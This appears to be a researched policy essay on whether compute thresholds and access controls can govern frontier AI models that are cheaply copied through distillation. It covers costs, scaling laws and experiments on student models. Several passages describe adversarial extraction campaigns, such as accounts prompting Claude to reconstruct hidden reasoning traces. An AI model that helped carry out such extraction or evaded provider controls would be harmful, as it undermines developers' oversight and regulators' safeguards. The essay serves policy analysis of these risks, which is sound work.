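# Can governance keep pace when frontier AI models are cheap to copy?

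## What copying a model means and which controls it tests

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities at a small fraction of the teacher's cost, so distillation is both a routine engineering tool and a worry for governments. Most plans for governing the strongest models, often called frontier models, depend on monitoring the large clusters of chips that train them or on deciding who may use them. Both controls might fail to cover a cheaply trained student.

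### How developers build a model and sell access to it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights whenever it predicts badly. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet work as an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

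Post-training then gives the base model its skills as an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples and use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training. That figure comes from 2023 research, before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale, and it probably understates what leading developers now spend. Post-training is still the cheaper stage, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to it. Distillation of language models mostly happens during post-training.

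A developer with a finished model can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Such a model has open weights, and nobody can recall it. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, an interface through which software sends prompts to the model and receives answers. The customer gets text but not the weights, and usually not the probabilities that the model computed for each token. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that precedes the final answer. Companies typically obscure the full trace from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The newsletter Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, suggests that Google probably began hiding the traces of its Gemini models because it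 feared distillation. Hiding traces does not fully work, however. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes accounts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which yields a usable trace, though not the original one.

### Three practices under one name

People use the word "distillation" for three practices, and they require different kinds of access to the teacher.

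The original practice is to match the teacher's probabilities. Training a student on a teacher's outputs goes back to a 2006 paper by Bucilua and colleagues, as *KDFP* (2026) recounts, but the name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They observed that a model's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier that looks at a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and those ratios reflect what the model has learned about how things resemble each other. To make such small numbers count in training, they softened the probabilities with a "temperature" $T$. If the model gives option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its probability is

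$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 1 (invented numbers). At the normal setting, $T=1$, the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%, and a student would learn little beyond "BMW". At $T=5$ they are about 68%, 21% and 11%, so the student also learns how the wrong answers rank.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training material, so it could learn about 3s only from the large network's estimates of how much other digits looked like a 3. After they corrected a single setting that made the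 smaller network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

An API that returns only text withholds exactly this information. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call training on text alone "black-box" distillation, as opposed to the "white-box" kind, in which the student's developer can read the teacher's probabilities or internal states. The mathematics changes less than one might expect. With white-box access, the developer adjusts the student to shrink the difference between the two models' probabilities at every position in a text. With text alone, the developer has only the token $x_t$ that the teacher happened to produce at each position $t$, and treats it as if the teacher had given it a probability of one. If $p$ is the student's probability, the quantity to minimise becomes

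$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before that position. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Interconnects would rather call it synthetic data than distillation, and on the strict definition that is right. But hiding the probabilities does not shut the channel. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, notes that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. A copier who collects enough answers is therefore aiming at the same target with a noisier signal.

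The remaining practice is to have the teacher grade the student's own answers. A student trained by imitation learns only from situations the teacher gets into, so it has no example of how to recover from a mistake the teacher would never make. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. A coach who grades the novice's own moves is more useful. The lab's grading method scores every token with the teacher's probabilities, so it requires access to them.

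*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to grade a student model's work using only the teacher model's text. For each mathematics problem, the teacher compares several of its own solutions with the student's current attempts and writes a list of weighted criteria. It then marks each attempt pass or fail on each criterion, and the weighted share of passes becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. In one example, a partly correct attempt earned 17 of 22 points and one with a made-up derivation earned 5. Across four competition-mathematics tests, this method closed 74% of the gap between a small student and its teacher, against 42% for a standard method that used the teacher's probabilities. Both models were fairly small and belonged to the same family (Alibaba's Qwen), so the figures may not carry over to a frontier teacher, but they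 suggest that hiding probabilities is not much of a barrier to copying.

These practices differ from stealing the weights. A thief who takes the weights file has the complete model and doesn't need to train anything. The weights of the top open models come to only about one terabyte, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. A distiller never gets the file, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to the word "theft" because the model remains a black box to the distiller. "Copy" is also imprecise, because the student has its own weights. Whoever trains it needs a base model, and must either pay for pre-training or download open weights. The students in the experiments of Hong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues all began as open-weight models.

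Distillation is often legitimate. Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that accuses competitors of doing it illicitly. Interconnects says that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of that lead to good internal distillation from Opus. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Chinese-developed models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all went through a form of teacher grading in post-training. Companies also distil each other's models. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's admission in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum separates authorised distillation, which happens inside a company or under a permissive licence,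 from adversarial distillation, which often breaks a provider's terms of use, though the technique can be identical. The concern is with copying campaigns, which are organised, large-scale efforts to collect a model's outputs, against its provider's terms, to train another model. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

### What the controls take for granted

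Some controls target computing power, or compute. Regulators count training compute in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains.) A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Export controls on advanced chips also target compute, by restricting its supply.

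*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard case for governing AI through computing power. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control, but chips are physical objects. Very few firms can make them, sellers can refuse to supply them, and inspectors can measure how much computing they do. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place and uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it.

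These properties make compute convenient to govern, but a threshold protects the public only if dangerous ability requires a large, visible training run. This assumption rests on scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance rises predictably with training compute. Barnett divides the assumption into two conditions: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models trainable below the threshold must stay harmless. Distillation could undermine both. Pistillo and Villalobos list it among the legal loopholes in compute thresholds because a student model may come close to its teacher's ability with far less training compute and stay below the threshold.

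Distillation still requires a teacher model that somebody trained with a great deal of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, though it can speed the spread of existing abilities, even from models whose weights are secret. A compute threshold could therefore catch the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but miss the followers. Missing them would matter because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Once a dangerous model had spread, regulators would have to watch small clusters as well as giant ones.

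Access controls, the other family, are rules and checks on who may use a model, from where and for what. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool they can use. A company that keeps the file and rents out the tool can vet its customers, monitor what they ask, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane likens this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Access controls also cover what compute thresholds leave out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that thresholds and companies' own safety frameworks set out what developers must do as models grow more capable, but contain little about who downstream may obtain the capability.

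Restricting use through an interface assumes that whoever controls the interface controls the model's capabilities. Shevlane recognized that this could fail if outsiders can easily reproduce a system and pass it on without the restrictions, so limits on use need to be backed by limits on reproduction. His main examples were keeping weights and code private and protecting servers from theft. Distillation gets around these protections by using the answers that customers receive through the interface. Each answer reveals a little about the model, and enough of them can train a substitute. Closing a customer's account afterwards doesn't recover the answers already sent.

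Shevlane also pointed to a similar control outside AI. Some laboratories print DNA sequences to order, mostly for ordinary research, but a customer could in principle use the DNA to make a biological weapon. Suppliers therefore check what sequence a customer has ordered and who the customer is, a practice called provider screening. They built this system while the price of synthetic DNA was collapsing, a rare case of people developing a control on a technology as it became cheap. DNA printers have also spread beyond the specialist suppliers, and some biologists want manufacturers to build locks into the machines. The suppliers' position resembles that of an AI company whose customers may soon be able to do without it.

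Whether governance can keep pace with copying depends on three separate questions. The first is whether copying is still cheap when the cost includes the base model, the teacher's answers and the student's own training. If it isn't, compute rules remain mostly effective. The second is whether the copy performs well on hard and dangerous tasks as well as on the tests it was trained for. A cheap copy that fails at anything difficult would pose very little threat, and Sokhansanj argues that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to the abilities of near-frontier models. The third is whether a control still works once a copy has its own weights and runs on hardware the original developer has no access to.

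## What copying costs: calculations and theory

A copied model has four costs. Someone must pre-train the base model. The copier must then obtain the teacher's answers, train the student on them, and pay for staff and failed runs. How cheap copying looks depends mostly on which of these costs a calculation includes.

### A worked example

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but gave no token counts. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens of output, 13 million exchanges would yield 26 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so that output would cost about $1.04 million today. At the $50 per million on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, it would cost $1.3 million. At the prices on Anthropic's *Pricing* page, it would cost $520,000 from Claude Opus 5.5 and $260,000 from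 Claude Sonnet 5.5. Prompts cost extra (about $208,000 with Fable 5.2, if they are as long as the answers), but customers who can wait for their results pay half price.

The student's training is easier to estimate in FLOP. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how its weights should change. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes roughly $6ND$ operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and $N$ then counts only the active ones. For a student with 32 billion active parameters, the copying stage takes

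$$6 \times (32\times10^{9}) \times (26\times10^{9}) \approx 5\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Pre-training the same student on 15 trillion tokens, also an assumed figure, takes about 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The copying stage therefore takes about 0.2% as much compute as the base run. This ratio is 26 billion tokens divided by 15 trillion, so it doesn't depend on the student's size.

A recent Korean model suggests that the assumptions are realistic. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active parameters, pre-trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for that training. The company planned to use 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. At that pace, the base run in the example would occupy those chips for about four months and the copying stage for about five hours.

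If a chip rents for $4 an hour, the base run costs about $6 million and the student's training on the answers about $11,000. The answers still cost about $1 million. Copying therefore adds 0.2% to the compute but around 17% to the bill, because the copier is mostly paying for computation on the provider's chips, which isn't counted in the copier's own training compute.

The weakest assumption is the figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000, which is plausible for long coding sessions. A much smaller training set can also work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI computing, calculates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens.

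| Assumed set of answers | Tokens | Price at $40 per million | Student training (FLOP) | Share of base run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens | 4 billion | $160,000 | 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.03% |
| 13 million of 2,000 | 26 billion | $1.04 million | 5.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.2% |
| 13 million of 10,000 | 130 billion | $5.2 million | 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.9% |
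| 13 million of 25,000 | 325 billion | $13 million | 6.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.2% |

The last two prices are probably too high, since much of the text in a long session is input from the customer's own software, and providers charge less for input. Even so, a large campaign against an expensive teacher could cost as much as pre-training a mid-sized base model. The share of compute is small in every row.

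"Almost nothing" is therefore a fair description of the compute that copying adds, but it describes the cost of the whole model only if the copier can download an open-weight base for free, as many can. SK Telecom published A.X K2, so a copier who wants a model of that size doesn't have to repeat its 70 days of training, which someone else has already paid for.

### Experiments, staff and further training

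Both training runs in the example work the first time, which is unrealistic. According to Epoch AI, final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on research computing. At OpenAI in 2024 they took about $500 million of $5 billion, and the share was similar at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The rest went largely on experiments. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the training cost of one of its models is disputed largely because it leaves these out. At OpenAI's ratio, a $6 million base run would be part of a $60 million research programme. A follower can probably spend less, because it learns from the leaders which ideas are worth trying.

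Staff cost less than computing, at least at companies that train their own models. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. A small team that starts from a free base model could easily spend more on staff than on computing, since it would still need skilled people but would avoid most of the computing.

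Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that training on a teacher's answers is only the start of post-training. Developers use sets of around a million prompts, and finding good prompts is often harder than getting the answers. They then generate and filter more data and run a great deal of reinforcement learning. Interconnects had already pointed out that the teacher can't do the reinforcement learning for the student, because the student must learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts uses most of the compute. SK Telecom's figures leave roughly 0.3 trillion tokens for post-training, more than ten times the 26 billion in the example.

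Anthropic claims that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, so copying strengthens the case for export controls. The imitation stage alone gives this claim little support, since it would need 512 chips only for an afternoon. The claim is more convincing for reinforcement learning and for the base model. Interconnects describes paid access to a strong model as a way of getting more compute without owning it. That suits a company that has money but can't buy enough chips.

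### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Copying is one of several ways in which a given level of ability becomes cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of the consequences. An investment $i$ buys an amount of computation $f_h(i)$, which depends on hardware prices. That computation buys performance $p$, which depends on the quality of the algorithms:

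$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Both functions improve with time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Such an improvement lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gets developers a better model for the same budget (the performance effect). If efficiency rises tenfold, a model that used to cost $100 million costs $10 million, and a developer who still has $100 million can train one that would have cost $1 billion. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first and stay ahead while older abilities spread. They have also been raising their budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

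A lead of this sort gives limited protection. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of performance, followers will eventually reach it, however far ahead the leader is by then. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use the interval to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The lead also shrinks where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them little since.

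In its basic form, the model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods and uses only models they have trained themselves. Distillation fits neither assumption, since it helps followers most and relies on somebody else's model. Pilz and colleagues also consider APIs, but as an arrangement in which the developer keeps control of how people use the model. The larger problem is that their curves are illustrative and their slopes weren't measured. The curves show why followers arrive later, but they can't show what a regulator planning defences would most like to know, which is whether the delay is three months or three years.

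### Strong teachers and small students

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, did take measurements. The team, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and looked for a formula to predict how good a student would be. Their yardstick was cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token: the lower, the better. In ordinary training, a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of data reaches a cross-entropy of about

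$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$E$ is the error that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as the model and its data grow. For a student with $N_S$ parameters that learns from $D_S$ tokens, they found

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

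Here $L_S$ is the student's cross-entropy, $L_T$ is the teacher's, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the cross-entropy the same student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of data. The remaining letters are positive constants that the team estimated from its experiments.

The formula gives the student's error as the teacher's error, $L_T$, plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks with a bigger student or more data, but grows with a better teacher, whose predictions are harder to match. Improving the teacher therefore helps the student at first, but past a certain point the penalty grows faster than the teacher's error falls, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The turning point depends on how well the student could have learned alone, which is only partly a matter of its size. The formula's predictions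 came within about 1% of the measured values.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation makes better use of compute than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of training that rises with the student's size. If someone has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training produces a better student with the same total compute. For a copier, the teacher already exists, because the provider trained it to serve paying customers.

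Other experiments disagree about how soon the capacity gap appears. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters gained 4.3% on later tests from a teacher of its own size, 3.5% from one with 3.8 billion parameters and 2.8% from one with 8 billion, when each teacher had been trained on 300 billion tokens. *ForkLeft* (2026) found no such decline with diffusion models, which refine many words at once instead of writing from left to right. The average gain of an 8-billion-parameter student rose from 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points when a stronger teacher replaced a weaker one, and the trend had not flattened. These results are compatible if the strongest teacher in *ForkLeft* was still too weak for the gains to start falling. Lambert describes a situation closer to an API customer's. He reports that the leading open projects on reasoning have struggled to switch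 to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, surprising model often works best.

A copier can make a copy only so small before it loses much of the original's ability. Epoch AI lists the scores of R1 and its student models on AIME, a mathematics competition. R1, with 37 billion active parameters, scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. It is therefore much more realistic to make a copy that runs in a data centre than an equally good one that runs on a phone.

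The formula can't predict how good a copy of a frontier model would be. As *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the formula concerns students that learn from a teacher during pre-training. Unlike most copiers, those students also had access to the teacher's full probabilities and started without a finished base model. In addition, cross-entropy averages over all kinds of text, so a student might come very close to its teacher on that average and still lack a rare skill, such as finding a flaw in software.

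### Whether a follower with a tenth of the compute can keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether efficiency could make up for a gap of that size. That depends on whether efficient methods help the smaller spenders more, since a method that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

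On this view, other companies seem unlikely to out-invent the leaders, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, some of the best ideas help more at larger scale, and the richest companies can pay researchers the most.

Replicating the leaders' innovations is more promising. Ideas spread as researchers gossip and change jobs, and hearing that something works encourages others to try it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months. In biology, a small academic team built a program that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team's program scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and used perhaps half the compute.

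Epoch AI still doubts that replication could close a tenfold gap. A follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep working during those months. The leaders also read the followers' papers. MiniMax and Zhipu AI continue to spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests they cannot simply copy what works. DeepSeek's R1 may be a counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and very tentatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much. If the guess is right, R1 came close to o1 on at least some tests with a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that reasoning models were an unusually large breakthrough and that another could have the same effect.

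Distillation passes the asymmetry test best, based on a handful of comparisons. DeepSeek distilled R1 into existing open models, which then reached scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their scores would have taken at least a hundred times as much. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one ingredient, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. A fourfold reduction would leave the follower at a 2.5-fold disadvantage.

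That guess concerns a follower who wants a broad rival to the best models. Someone who wants one narrow skill may save far more, as the difference between MATH and GPQA suggests, and a dangerous skill could well be narrow. Counting tokens and FLOP can't establish whether the ability to design a pathogen or break into a network would be as easy to copy as skill at competition mathematics. That requires testing student models on tasks they were not trained on.

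## Experiments on how good the copies are

To measure a copy, researchers give one test to the student before training, to the same student after training, and to the teacher. If the three scores are $s_0$, $s_1$ and $t$, the student has closed this share of the gap:

$$\frac{s_1-s_0}{t-s_0}$$

A student that rises from 20 to 50 on a test where its teacher scores 60 has closed 75% of the original gap. This percentage depends heavily on the test. A student can close most of the gap on one test and fall further behind on another, as early copies of ChatGPT did.

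### Cheap copies of ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 a few companies had the only good AI assistants, and they kept the weights private. Meta had recently made LLaMA, a family of base models, available to researchers. Two university teams turned it into an assistant for a few hundred dollars.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, as the teacher. They gave it 175 human-written instructions and had it produce similar ones. For less than $500, they collected 52,000 instructions with the teacher's answers. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this data took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost under $100. Five student authors then compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the teacher's 89 times.

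LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) trained a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT, another closed model, that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. LMSYS did not pay for the conversations, and the training cost about $300. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good on 45% of the questions.

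Neither price includes the base model. LMSYS put the pre-training of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA at 82,000 chip-hours, while Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24.

Both teams also acknowledged that their evaluations were weak. The Alpaca team judged its own model and noticed that it often made things up. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. LMSYS called its own evaluation "non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and mathematics, both of which Vicuna did badly. Many people in the industry nevertheless concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

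### Style without substance

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training a range of models to imitate ChatGPT. The base models had between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the ChatGPT answers came from about 50,000 shared conversations, and the rest came from a research collection and public chat channels.

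About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The team was surprised at how good the copies looked.

On standard benchmarks, by contrast, more imitation data barely changed the scores and sometimes lowered them. The team used MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia). On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it imitated ChatGPT and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31.

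The student models had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model used a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered the same prompt again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the team asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. The student model's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong.

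A crowd worker with no expertise and little time can see that an answer is fluent and well organised, but may not notice that it is false. The team also removed coding prompts from the comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, so the 70% figure leaves out one of the areas where the students did badly. GPT-4 showed much the same preferences as the crowd workers when it did the judging, which casts doubt on Vicuna's 92% as well.

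Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained new student models on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter student's score rose from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap with ChatGPT. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 17 to 22, closing 36%. Some of this gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, since the test accepts only exact matches to the expected answer. Even so, copying one skill is much easier than copying ChatGPT well enough to rival it.

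The quality of the base model mattered more than the amount of imitation data. Students with larger base models did steadily better on every benchmark. The researchers' explanation is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data, so it could teach a student to present what it already knew but could add little new knowledge. It might even do harm, because a student trained on confident answers to questions it can't answer may be learning to guess.

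Despite their paper's title, Gudibande and colleagues thought that broad imitation might work with a far larger and more varied set of answers, or with a better base model. They also noted that they had tried only simple methods. By 2025, open-weight base models were much better, and copiers could learn from a richer kind of answer.

### What reasoning traces changed

Most of ChatGPT's answers in 2023 gave a conclusion with at most a short explanation. A reasoning trace also contains the attempts, checks and changes of direction before the conclusion, so it can show a student model how to use knowledge it already has.

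In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and fully visible reasoning traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained a very large base model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers and the right format, and the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 came from a longer version of this process. DeepSeek then used R1 to teach a set of smaller models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these included existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen students on about 800,000 selected samples, without reinforcement learning.

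DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that this model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by reinforcement learning alone may not match distilled ones, even when the training is large-scale. A plausible reason is that a weak model seldom solves hard problems, so reinforcement learning has few successful attempts to strengthen. In distillation, the teacher's traces supply them.

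The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which a copier doesn't have to pay.

The 32-billion-parameter student came closer to R1 on math than on science. It closed 86% of the gap between the ordinary assistant version of the same Qwen model and R1 on AIME, 77% on a set of 500 competition math problems, and 58% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. GPQA probably depends more on knowledge, which Gudibande and colleagues found hardest to copy.

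In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how few traces a student needs. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them. The model was closed, but its API still returned the reasoning at the time. They discarded faulty items and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces.

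Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team then changed how the model ran during the test. When it was about to stop reasoning, the software blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find its own mistakes. This raised the score to 56.7%, close to the teacher's 60.0%.

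The choice of examples mattered a great deal. The student scored 36.7% when trained on 1,000 random examples, compared with 50.0% on the 1,000 selected ones. With all 59,000 it scored 53.3%, but the training took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. AIME has 30 questions, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single question, which is too small to show whether the other 58,000 examples helped.

An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the set of 1,000 as correct, so the student can't have gained much from memorising them. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already exposed the base model to a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability. Gudibande and colleagues made a similar point about imitation in 2023. Imitation worked better here because the 2025 base model had more ability to activate.

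If that is right, much of a good copy's value comes from the open-weight base model, which a provider can't take back by cutting off the copier. More data from the same teacher still helps, but with diminishing returns. Another 32-billion-parameter student scored 63.3% on AIME after training on 17,000 R1 examples, while DeepSeek's own student scored 72.6% after training on about 800,000.

Small students gain less, as the scores of R1's smaller students showed, and a stronger teacher doesn't reliably help them. Lambert reports that some open projects, including OpenThoughts, which builds training sets of reasoning examples, have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers. This is surprising if a copy is simply a weaker version of its teacher, but experiments with agents suggest one explanation.

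### Copying an agent from its actions

Agents are harder to imitate because their tasks take many steps, and one early mistake can leave the student in a situation the teacher never faced. The provider can hide the agent's reasoning but not its actions, because they take place in the customer's own software.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, studied how much a student model can learn from a teacher's actions alone. Their teacher was DeepSeek V3.1, an open model whose reasoning they withheld so that they could compare the results with training on the full traces. They put the teacher's successful actions, or hints drawn from them, into a small model's prompt, and the small model had to write its own reasoning and complete the task. They trained it with and without this help at the same time, rewarding it for finishing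 the task and penalizing it when the two versions differed. By the end of training, it could complete the task without the help.

On a travel-planning test, the new method raised the score of a student with 8 billion parameters from 23.6% to 44.1%, close to the teacher's 45.0%. The usual method, which imitates the teacher's full reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning, reached 32.3%. On simulated customer service for a shop, the new method raised the student's score from 3.4% to 31.1%, compared with 29.1% for the usual method and 51.3% for the teacher. Imitating only the teacher's actions reached 12.8%. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore hinders simple copying efforts more than sophisticated ones.

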